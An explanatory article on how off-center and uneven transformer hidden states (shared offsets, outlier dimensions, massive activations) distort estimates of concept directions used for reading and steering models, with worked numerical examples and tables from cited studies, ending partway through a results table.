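# How Off-Center and Uneven Activations Distort Estimates of Concept Directions, and How to Correct for It

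## Hidden states, concept directions and the zero point

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model along which researchers think a property of text, such as sentiment or formality, varies. They estimate it from examples, then use it to detect the property in new text, compare it with other properties, or push the model's output towards it. The usual methods work best when the model's internal vectors are spread evenly around zero, but in most models they are all shifted well away from zero in roughly the same direction. A few coordinates also have far larger means or variances than the rest, and at a handful of tokens a single coordinate can be thousands of times larger than normal. An estimated direction may therefore reflect one of these features more than the concept.

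### Hidden states

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds one vector of d numbers for every token. That vector is the token's hidden state, or activation vector. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 on which much of this research relies, d is 768 and there are 12 layers. Each layer adds its result to what it received, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write as

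x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + F(x(ℓ−1)),

where ℓ is the number of the layer and F is the layer's own computation. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds can persist through many later ones, and the vectors tend to get longer with depth. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports average lengths for a 46-layer version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models: roughly 940 at the lowest layer, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last. A vector of length 100 would be a large change at the bottom of that model and a negligible one at the top.

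Many papers use "activation" for the whole vector, but Sun and colleagues use it for a single number in the vector. The term "massive activation" follows their usage.

### Estimating a direction

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, cites as evidence linear representations of place and time, and a direction that separates true statements from false ones across diverse topics. But Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of different claims. They also mention that some models arrange the days of the week and the months in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

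To estimate a concept direction, researchers choose texts, record a model's hidden states for them, and calculate a vector from those states. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi et al., 2025) surveys more than 130 papers and lists the options at each step. The texts can be pairs that differ only in the concept, which isolate it better than unrelated texts do. Researchers can record hidden states at one layer or all of them, and can use the last token, the token that mentions the concept, or an average over all tokens.

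For the calculation, the simplest method is the difference of means. Let μ₊ be the mean hidden state of the examples with the property and μ₋ the mean of the examples without it. Then

δ = μ₊ − μ₋.

An early version, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the method as subtracting one prompt's hidden state from the other's and adding the result at one token position. The paper describes the later Contrastive Activation Addition as averaging the differences over many pairs and adding the result at every position during generation. According to Wehner and colleagues, larger sets give better vectors.

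"Without the property" can mean two things. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes contrasting a property with its opposite (positive against negative sentiment) from contrasting it with its absence (positive sentiment against text that lacks it), and the two contrasts may give different vectors. Where no matched negatives exist, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes the common shortcut of subtracting the mean of the full data set from the mean of the examples with the property. If a fraction p of the data set has the property, the result is (1 − p)δ, which has the same direction as δ but is shorter.

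Principal component analysis (PCA) takes another route. It subtracts the mean x̄ from a set of n vectors and looks for the unit vector w along which they vary most, that is, the w that maximises

(1/n) Σ (w · (xᵢ − x̄))².

This w is the first principal component. The second has the greatest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. *Representation Engineering* (2023) applies PCA to differences between paired hidden states and uses the first component as a "reading vector" for the concept. Unlike the difference of means, PCA in this form does not use information about which examples have the property. Wehner and colleagues report the objection that the direction of highest variance may not be the one that separates positive from negative examples.

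### Reading, comparing and steering

To read a concept, one takes the dot product of a hidden state with the direction: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. To steer, one adds a multiple of the vector to the hidden states while the model runs,

x′ = x + βδ,

where β sets the strength. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does both with one vector per trait. The study has a model play economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, averages the layer-20 hidden states over the model's response and projects them onto the trait's vector to get a score; it then intervenes at the same layer with positive and negative β to see whether the choices change. Reading also has a use before training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how projections onto such a vector can flag individual training samples likely to shift a model's personality.

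A direction that predicts a concept well may still steer the model poorly. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), probes (small classifiers that predict the concept from hidden states) were most accurate at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, but steering had its greatest effect at layer 20. Probe weights and steering vectors also change differently when a coordinate is rescaled. If a change of units doubles every value in a coordinate, a displacement along it doubles too, but a probe's weight must halve to give the same reading. Yao and colleagues conclude that probe weights and steering vectors are different kinds of object, even though both are stored as lists of d numbers, and that exchanging one for the other assumes a particular geometry.

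Comparison needs a measure of similarity, and the usual one is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, but it does depend on where zero is, because it measures the angle between them as seen from zero. Adding the same vector to every hidden state can therefore change all the cosines, even though the differences between hidden states stay the same.

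This makes the average cosine of random pairs a convenient check on how evenly the vectors spread. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, used it to measure anisotropy, the uneven spread of hidden states over directions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, write the estimate for n random token pairs as

A = (1/n) Σ cos(xᵢ, yᵢ).

If all directions were equally likely, A would be close to 0. Individual cosines would scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.25 for 16 dimensions and about 0.04 for 768. A cosine of 0.3 between two random tokens would therefore be common in 16 dimensions but very unlikely in 768. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares real transformers with simulated vectors and finds that the transformers' average cosines are far outside the range that evenly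 spread directions would produce. In GPT-2, Ethayarajh measured an average of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer.

A high average cosine between the hidden states of random words changes what other cosines mean. Suppose a word's hidden states in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95. If hidden states were spread evenly across directions, this would indicate that context barely affects the word's hidden state. But if random words average 0.99, as in an example from Ethayarajh, two occurrences of the same word are on average less similar than two random words.

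### A formula for the shared offset

A simple model accounts for much of this. Write each hidden state as

x = b + a f + v,

where b is a shared offset that every hidden state contains, f is the concept direction, a is the strength of the concept in this particular text, and v is all other variation. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, use this decomposition to explain why the mean of a set of examples makes a poor steering vector. Assume that v averages out to zero over many examples, and let a₊ and a₋ be the average strengths of the concept in the two sets. A single mean then keeps the offset,

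μ₊ ≈ b + a₊ f,

while in a difference of two means it cancels:

μ₊ − μ₋ ≈ (b + a₊ f) − (b + a₋ f) = (a₊ − a₋) f.

b cancels whatever its size, even if it is unknown. But it must be the same in both sets, so the hidden states should come from the same layer and from comparable tokens. The assumption that v has the same average in both sets is less likely to hold. If the positive examples are also longer or more formal, the averages of v differ, and that difference stays in the estimate.

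An experiment by Jorgensen and colleagues with GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, shows how large the offset can be. They averaged the hidden states of fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories at layer 29 and ranked the words of the vocabulary by their dot product with each mean. The top five words were the same for all three genres, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the mean hidden state of a general sample of text, the top words included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy, "humankind" and "interstellar" for science fiction, and "victorious" and "cheering" for sports. This is one layer of an old model, but more recent work makes a similar correction. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the mean over 100 assorted words from the hidden state of a word such as "Jupiter", because otherwise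 the component common to all words dominates the cosine similarities.

Subtracting an opposite cancels the offset, but it also brings in a second feature. An earlier post, *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023), works through the popular steering vector "love minus hate". The activations for both words contain b, so subtracting them leaves the love feature minus the hate feature. Unless love and hate lie on one line, the result is a mixture of two concepts. The post also suggests, without testing it, why models have an offset. Transformers rescale each hidden state to a standard length before the next computation, so half a unit of f and five units of f would become identical on their own. When each is added to a common b, the results point in different directions, so weak and strong features remain distinguishable after rescaling.

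The offset affects readings even when the direction is right. The dot product of x with δ includes the constant b · δ, so a reading of zero does not mean that the concept is neutral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) handles this by drawing a line through the two class means and placing its origin at the overall mean, since the original zero may lie far outside the data.

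### Three distortions and a small example

The shared offset is one of three common distortions. The second is outlier dimensions, also called rogue dimensions, which are coordinates whose mean or variance across tokens is far larger than that of the others. The third is massive activations, which are very large single values at particular tokens and coordinates. Sun and colleagues count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. In short test sentences run through Meta's LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among about 40,000 values.

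An offset and uneven variance can occur separately. Timkey and van Schijndel consider a coordinate that is large but nearly constant, which raises every cosine without changing which pairs look more alike. They also consider a coordinate with a mean near zero and a huge variance, which determines which pairs look alike but doesn't show up in the average cosine. Outlier dimensions raise anisotropy only if their mean is far from zero, although *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) states that they necessarily do. The same paper cites an earlier finding that multilingual BERT is highly anisotropic but has no outlier dimensions. Its own measurements found some, so that model is a doubtful example of an offset on its own. The evidence on massive activations is clearer. Sun and colleagues identified 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, using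 a criterion that requires large values at many tokens, and none coincided with a coordinate that carries massive activations. Massive activations also barely change from one input to the next, so they can dominate the length of a hidden state while adding little variance (*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, 2026).

Different distortions need different corrections. Subtracting a mean removes a constant but leaves each coordinate's variance unchanged, while dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation makes the variances equal. Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, so the most important choice in correcting for them is which tokens to use. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) computed all their measures after centering, but their predictions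 still improved when they left out rogue dimensions.

Eight four-dimensional hidden states are enough to follow most of these effects by hand. They are the vectors (10, ±5, ±1, ±1), with every combination of signs.

| Dimension | Values | Mean | Variance | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | shared offset |
| 2 | ±5 | 0 | 25 | outlier dimension |
| 3 | ±1 | 0 | 1 | concept |
| 4 | ±1 | 0 | 1 | ordinary variation |

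In the notation above, b = (10, 0, 0, 0), f = (0, 0, 1, 0), a is +1 or −1, and v = (0, ±5, 0, ±1). The example is simpler than real data because it puts the mean far from zero in dimension 1 and the high variance in dimension 2, whereas the rogue dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel found have both. It also has no massive activations.

The four vectors with a = +1 have the mean (10, 0, 1, 0), and the other four have the mean (10, 0, −1, 0). The difference is (0, 0, 2, 0), which points exactly along the concept direction f. The positive mean alone has a cosine of 0.10 with f. Steering with it would move the hidden states ten units along the offset for every unit along the concept direction, and reading with it would give dot products of 101 for positive examples and 99 for negative ones.

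The difference of means is exact here only because the signs balance. Dropping one positive example, (10, −5, 1, −1), changes the estimate to (0, 1.67, 2, 0.33). The offset still cancels, but the outlier dimension no longer does, and the estimated direction is about 40 degrees away from the concept.

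## Measuring the shared offset and finding outlier dimensions

One pass over a broad sample of text is enough to measure the shared offset and find the outlier dimensions. Both can differ greatly between layers of the same model, so the hidden states should come from the layer where the concept direction will be estimated. The first token of each text often has massive activations, so it is safest to leave it out.

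### The length of the mean against the spread

The mean of n hidden states, b = (1/n) Σ xᵢ, estimates the offset. Its length |b| means little on its own, because hidden states get longer with depth. It becomes informative next to the average distance of a hidden state from the mean,

D = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − b|.

If the ratio r = D/|b| is well below 1, the hidden states cluster away from zero and all point in roughly the same direction. If r is well above 1, the offset is a minor part of each vector. In the eight-vector example, |b| is 10 and every vector lies √27 ≈ 5.2 from the mean, so r is 0.52.

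The average cosine of random pairs measures nearly the same thing. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, show that it doesn't require going through the pairs. Scale every hidden state to length 1 and add up the results to get a vector S. The average cosine over all distinct pairs is then

A = (|S|² − n) / (n² − n).

For large n, this is the squared length of the mean unit vector. If the deviations from b all have about the same length and point in unrelated directions, then A ≈ 1/(1 + r²). The average cosine is then about 0.92 for r = 0.3, 0.61 for r = 0.8, and 0.14 for r = 2.5.

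Neither number separates the offset from outlier dimensions. A coordinate with a huge variance adds to D, which makes the offset look too small relative to everything else. Without its outlier dimension, the eight-vector example would have a ratio of 0.14 instead of 0.52.

Ethayarajh used the cosine measure and found an offset in every layer of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 except ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its characters and uses neither context nor position. (BERT and ELMo are earlier models that read text in both directions.) *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) repeated the measurement with 1,000 random words and found far more anisotropy in GPT-2 and XLNet than in BERT and ELECTRA. It also reports that anisotropy in BERT increases steadily across the layers, whereas Ethayarajh found much more in the second-to-last layer than in the last.

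### Measurements in GPT-2 and Gemma-2

Adler and colleagues measured both lengths at every layer of the smallest GPT-2 and of Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from 2024. A selection of their values:

| Model | Layer | Length of the mean | Average distance from it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 (input) | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 |
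| GPT-2 | 10 | 99.1 | 67.9 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2 | 0 (input) | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2 | 4 | 49.9 | 55.3 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-2 | 13 | 94.5 | 65.5 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2 | 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 |

The offset grows from about 35 at layer 1 to 379 in GPT-2, and from about 25 to 424 in Gemma-2. The ratios change less. Between layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2, the offset nearly triples, but the spread grows almost as fast, and the offset clearly outgrows it only in the last two layers. In Gemma-2, the spread exceeds the offset up to layer 7, and the ratio stays between about 0.6 and 0.75 from layer 12 onwards.

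These figures describe averages, not single hidden states. For each of the 1,000 most frequent token types (entries in the model's vocabulary), Adler and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all its occurrences in a sample of web text. The table gives the mean of those 1,000 averages and their distance from it. Each type has equal weight, so "the" counts only as much as the thousandth most frequent type, and rarer types, which make up about a third of the text, are excluded. Gemma-2's start-of-text token, which always comes first, is frequent enough to be among the 1,000. But because its weight is one in a thousand, even a vector 100 times longer than the others would move the mean by only a tenth of their typical length.

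Averaging affects the spread more, because it removes all variation between occurrences of the same token. The same paper reports that differences between token types make up 52% of the variance of single hidden states at layer 4 of Gemma-2. If that share also applies to the table, single hidden states lie about 1/√0.52 ≈ 1.4 times as far from the centre as the averages do, and the ratio at that layer is about 1.5 rather than 1.1. The gap should widen with depth, because token identity explains less of the variance in later layers. Ethayarajh's average cosine of 0.6 for layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 corresponds to a ratio of 0.82, almost exactly what Adler and colleagues found for their averages. Part of that agreement is probably coincidence, because the averages understate the spread.

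Ethayarajh also reports that, on average, a fixed vector for a word explains less than 5% of the variance in that word's hidden states. This is compatible with the 52%, which describes how hidden states differ across the whole vocabulary rather than among occurrences of one word.

### Finding outlier dimensions

We can find which coordinates account for the offset and the spread by computing the mean bₖ and standard deviation σₖ of each coordinate k across tokens. The squared means add up to |b|², and the variances σₖ² add up to the average squared distance from b, so we can calculate each coordinate's share of both. In the eight-vector example, dimension 1 accounts for the whole offset and dimension 2 for 25/27, or 93%, of the variance.

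It helps to list coordinates with a large constant offset separately from those with a large variance, because the two need different corrections. Adler and colleagues use a single criterion for both. They flag a coordinate if, at some layer, its root mean square over the token averages exceeds 15 times the median for that layer. The root mean square is √(bₖ² + σₖ²), so a large constant bₖ and a large fluctuation σₖ around zero can give the same value. Their criterion selects 10 of 768 coordinates in GPT-2, 25 of 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, 14 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 53 of 5,120 in Qwen-3-14B. The factor of 15 is a practical choice, based on the wide gap in magnitude between these coordinates and the rest. Flagged coordinates can still be useful. In Gemma-2, for example, the high-variance coordinates help to distinguish token types.

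Excess kurtosis reduces the search to one number. Take the d values in a single hidden state, with mean m and standard deviation s, and compute

K = (1/d) Σ (xₖ − m)⁴ / s⁴ − 3.

K is close to 0 if the values follow a normal distribution, and it rises steeply when a few are much larger than the rest. For a vector with 768 coordinates, it can reach about 763 when only one coordinate is nonzero.

Kurtosis is therefore useful for detecting outlier coordinates but not for counting them. Suppose 767 coordinates have ordinary values with a standard deviation of 1 and one has the value 30. K is then about 220. If a second coordinate also has the value 30, K falls to about 185, because the second outlier makes the first less exceptional. K also doesn't identify which coordinates are outliers. It is computed for one token at a time, so it can't distinguish a coordinate that is large at every token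 from a massive activation at this one. And if an offset is spread evenly over all the coordinates, K stays near 0 however large the offset is.

Machina and Mercer point out that outlier dimensions depend on the choice of axes. In the eight-vector example, dimensions 2 and 3 have variances of 25 and 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees in that plane makes both variances 13, so the outlier is no longer visible in any one coordinate. But the vectors still vary just as strongly along the same line, and principal component analysis would still find it. Rotation doesn't change the offset's length, the distances or the cosines, but it does change kurtosis and per-coordinate statistics.

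### Why LayerNorm does not remove the offset

Many transformers contain an operation called LayerNorm, which subtracts a mean, so it can look as if the model already centers its own hidden states. But LayerNorm subtracts a different mean. Applied to a hidden state x, it computes

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − m·1)/s + c,

where m and s are again the mean and standard deviation of the d numbers in x, 1 is the vector of all ones, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and g and c are vectors learned in training. The subtraction takes one number, the average over this token's coordinates, away from every coordinate. Mean-centering takes away a whole vector, the average over many tokens.

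In the eight-vector example, the hidden state (10, 5, 1, 1) has an m of 4.25, and subtracting it gives (5.75, 0.75, −3.25, −3.25). After the same step for all eight vectors, their mean is (7.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5), which has length 8.7, compared with 10 before. Subtracting m removes only the part of the offset that is equal in all coordinates, and dividing by s afterwards rescales each vector but doesn't center them at zero. Gemma-2 and the Llama models use a variant called RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract anything. In all these models, each layer normalizes a copy of the hidden state for its own computation, and the running sum passes to the next layer unnormalized.

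LayerNorm can even create an offset, because it adds the same vector c to every token. Machina and Mercer describe a related effect that follows from the formula. The coordinates of (x − m·1)/s always add up to zero. If y is the output of LayerNorm, dividing each of its coordinates by gₖ and adding up the results therefore gives

Σ yₖ/gₖ = Σ cₖ/gₖ,

which is the same number for every token. Unless it happens to be zero, all outputs lie on the same side of a plane through the origin and share a component perpendicular to it. That component stays small if c is short relative to g.

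### Explanations from embedding matrices

Much of the research on the origin of anisotropy concerns embedding matrices rather than hidden states. The input matrix holds one learned vector per vocabulary token, and the model looks up these vectors before the first layer. The output matrix also holds one vector eᵢ per token, and the model scores each candidate next token by the dot product eᵢ · h, where h is the final hidden state. Some models use one matrix for both purposes, a practice called weight tying.

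An older explanation starts from the output matrix. At each training step, the correct token's vector moves towards the hidden state h, and every other token's vector moves away from it. A rare token is almost always wrong, so its vector keeps moving away from the hidden states. Researchers call this the "common enemy effect".

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) argues that this explanation is incomplete. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong ones 0.3 and 0.2. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, moves the three tokens' vectors by +0.5h, −0.3h and −0.2h, each multiplied by the step size. These moves add up to zero, and because probabilities always sum to 1, the same holds for any vocabulary. SGD therefore leaves the mean of the vectors unchanged, even when individual vectors move a long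 way.

Most language models are trained with Adam instead, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the square root of its second moment, a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency, so the same gradient moves a token about 10 times farther if the token is 100 times rarer. If the third token in the example is 100 times rarer than the other two, the moves become +0.5h, −0.3h and −2h, which no longer cancel. They sum to −1.8h, so the mean shifts by −0.6h times the step size.

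To test this, they trained models with 125 million to 760 million parameters using Coupled Adam, a modified optimizer that gives all tokens' embeddings the same averaged second moment. The length of the mean embedding was 0.63 to 0.82 times the average embedding length under standard Adam, but only 0.01 to 0.03 times under Coupled Adam. The correlation between the embeddings' cosines and similarity ratings for word pairs also rose, from between 0.03 and 0.16 to between 0.55 and 0.58. Since the runs differed only in how the optimizer treated the embeddings' second moments, this is strong evidence that standard Adam's treatment of them causes the shift in the embeddings.

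An offset in the output matrix is much weaker evidence about hidden states. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) subtract the mean from the output matrix after every training step. This lowers all the scores for the next token by the same amount, μ · h, where μ is the mean output embedding and h is the hidden state, so the predicted probabilities and the gradients stay the same. If the model has separate input and output matrices, every other parameter then develops as it would have without the subtraction, apart from rounding errors, so the hidden states keep their offset even though the output matrix no longer has one.

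The values for GPT-2 also suggest that the two offsets are largely separate. The mean has a length of 2.4 at the input and 34.8 after the first layer, so most of the offset in the hidden states arises inside the network. Input matrices vary a great deal between models. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, compared six models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters and found that the input embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B were about 60 times more anisotropic than those of the next most anisotropic model.

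### Explanations for hidden states

Adam also appears to cause outlier dimensions in hidden states, but by a different mechanism. It scales the step for each parameter separately, so its result depends on the coordinate axes. Rotating a network's parameters before training and rotating them back afterward would not change the model SGD produces, but it would change the one Adam produces. This dependence on the axes could explain why large values collect in a few coordinates.

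Two training runs of the same 12-million-parameter transformer support this. Both used TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories, but one used Adam and the other used SGD with momentum (which averages successive steps and doesn't depend on the axes either). The excess kurtosis of the middle-layer hidden states rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the runs differed in length as well as optimizer. Results from a model this small also may not hold for large ones. The kurtosis values don't show whether the SGD model has a shared offset, since an offset spread over many coordinates would not raise them.

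Another explanation involves training dynamics. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) first tracked each token's input embedding across checkpoints saved during training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. The correlation was only −0.2 in the smaller of two EuroBERT models and about +0.1 in the larger. Bernas and colleagues treat EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same pattern, but the larger model's correlation has the opposite sign.

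They then extracted a small set of directions from the hidden states to approximate the surface on which nearby states lie. The training gradients were unusually strong along those directions, and more uneven there than along an equal number of directions perpendicular to the surface. Training thus seems to reinforce directions along which the hidden states already vary. This could explain how uneven variance grows, but not how it starts. Also, a gradient concentrated in a few directions does not necessarily shift the mean.

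### Whether all transformers are anisotropic

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* attributes the effect to self-attention, which lets each token draw on other tokens, rather than to the training objective alone. Machina and Mercer offer as a counterexample the models with at least 410 million parameters in EleutherAI's Pythia family. In the final layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the average cosine between two random tokens is 0.14, an angle of about 82 degrees.

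The output matrices of these models are also unusually even. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly even spread, they score between 0.73 and 0.82, while the highest value in earlier work was 0.52. Subtracting the mean brings them close to 1, so almost all of their unevenness comes from an offset. In Falcon-7B, however, subtracting the mean made little difference.

The counterexample applies mainly to the end of the network. In the middle layers of the 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, the average cosine is high, especially in the larger model. It drops sharply only in the last layer and the final LayerNorm. Concept directions often come from middle layers, where these models still have a large offset. The two smallest models (70 million and 160 million parameters) have anisotropic output matrices.

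It is unclear why the larger Pythia models end up so even. Their final LayerNorm has a short c, both in absolute terms and relative to g, which keeps the shared component small. They also use separate input and output matrices, and Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg see the Pythia results as consistent with their view that the shift in embeddings originates on the output side. But the small Pythia models also have separate matrices, as does GPT-NeoX-20B, which is clearly less even despite its similar architecture and training data. Machina and Mercer also mention a later model with separate matrices and poor isotropy, and call for an experiment that varies only whether the matrices are separate.

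## Massive activations and the choice of tokens

Massive activations occur at very few tokens, but one such token can shift an average more than all the others together.

### Where massive activations occur

Sun and colleagues measured the largest values in three models:

| Model | Five largest magnitudes | Median | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477; 157 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 |
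| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 51; 47 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468; 303 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 |

Their criterion for a massive activation (a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median) is loose. They count four in LLaMA2-7B, although the fifth-largest activation is still nearly 800 times the median. In LLaMA2-13B the boundary is obvious, because the magnitudes drop from 781 to 51.

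Massive activations occur in the same coordinates for every text, but the tokens that have them depend on the model. In LLaMA2-13B, GPT-2 and MPT, only the first token has them. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period or newline has them too. In Mixtral, Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also occur at other delimiters and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". Fine-tuning a model for chat leaves their positions and values mostly unchanged.

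In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear abruptly after layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B, where the activations appear in layer 7 of 36 and the last two layers cancel them. Researchers often extract concept directions from the layers in between.

The same paper explains how a token acquires these values. In LLaMA2-7B they come from the feed-forward part of one early layer, which processes each token separately. For an affected coordinate k, its output is approximately

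λₖ (s · h)²,

where h is the token's normalized hidden state, s is a direction that all affected coordinates share, and λₖ is a very large factor. Because of the square, a token with twice the component along s gets a value four times as large. The shared direction also explains why the affected coordinates rise together and in nearly fixed ratios.

The first token aligns with s because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. It attends only to itself, so its attention step is the same linear map in every text. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position in seven models, at least 98.4% of the items produced massive activations, but the same items rarely did so later in a text. Periods and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they go through nearly the same computation as the first token.

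### Setting them to zero or to their mean

To test whether the models depend on these values, Sun and colleagues changed them in the layer where they first appear, then ran the rest of the computation as usual. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and average accuracy on five question sets.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy |
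|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting an equal number of ordinary values to zero had no effect. The two models therefore depend on the massive activations but not on how they vary from text to text. That variation is small. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as bias terms, like the constant b in y = Wx + b, which is the same for every input x.

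Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models. Replacing the massive activations with their means was again harmless. Zeroing them raised perplexity on WikiText from 7.26 to 18,441 in LLaMA-3.2-3B and from 10.89 to 110 in Falcon-7B, but only from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B, and it barely changed perplexity in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B. So massive activations are nearly constant in all these models, but only some of the models depend on them. Owen and colleagues found nothing that clearly predicts which ones do.

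### Attention sinks

Massive activations affect the rest of the text through attention. For each token, an attention head compares a query vector computed from that token with key vectors computed from it and all earlier tokens. The comparison gives weights that add to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. A token that gets most of the weight regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink.

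Normalization links the two phenomena. RMSNorm divides a hidden state by the root mean square of its coordinates, which turns (1000, 5, 1, 1) into about (2, 0.01, 0.002, 0.002) and (1000, −5, −1, 1) into almost the same vector. An ordinary hidden state such as (10, 5, 1, 1) becomes about (1.77, 0.89, 0.18, 0.18) and remains distinct from those of other tokens. All tokens with massive activations therefore produce nearly the same key regardless of the text, and many heads learn queries that match that key.

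Let C be the set of these tokens, pᵢ the attention weight that token i receives and vᵢ its value vector. Sun and colleagues split a head's output into

Σ pᵢ vᵢ (over tokens in C) + Σ pᵢ vᵢ (over all other tokens).

In LLaMA2-7B the first sum was nearly identical at every position and very similar across texts, so the head in effect adds a constant.

In trained models, removing massive activations weakens or removes the sinks. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, removed the first layer's feed-forward contribution to the start-of-text token in LLaMA3-8B. That token is normally a sink in 85% to 100% of the heads in the affected layers, but after the change it was a sink in none. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports only a partial effect in LLaMA-3.2-1B, where the first token's average share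 of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to 0.46. Some of the remaining 0.46 is unavoidable because the first token can attend only to itself. In a ten-token sentence, evenly spread attention would give the first token an average share of 0.29.

The order in which massive activations and attention sinks appear fits the same explanation. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. But models trained with a different architecture can form sinks without massive activations.

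### Whether a different architecture removes them

Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every attention head, so that the model no longer needed a token to supply the constant. The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as before. However, Owen and colleagues tried the same change in a LLaMA-style model with 1 billion parameters, and the largest activation was 1,512, compared with 1,416 without the change. Accuracy also fell slightly.

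Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. A selection of their results:

| Change to the model or its training | Largest value | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| extra normalization after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| bounded function instead of normalization | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| gate on each attention head | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
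| training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

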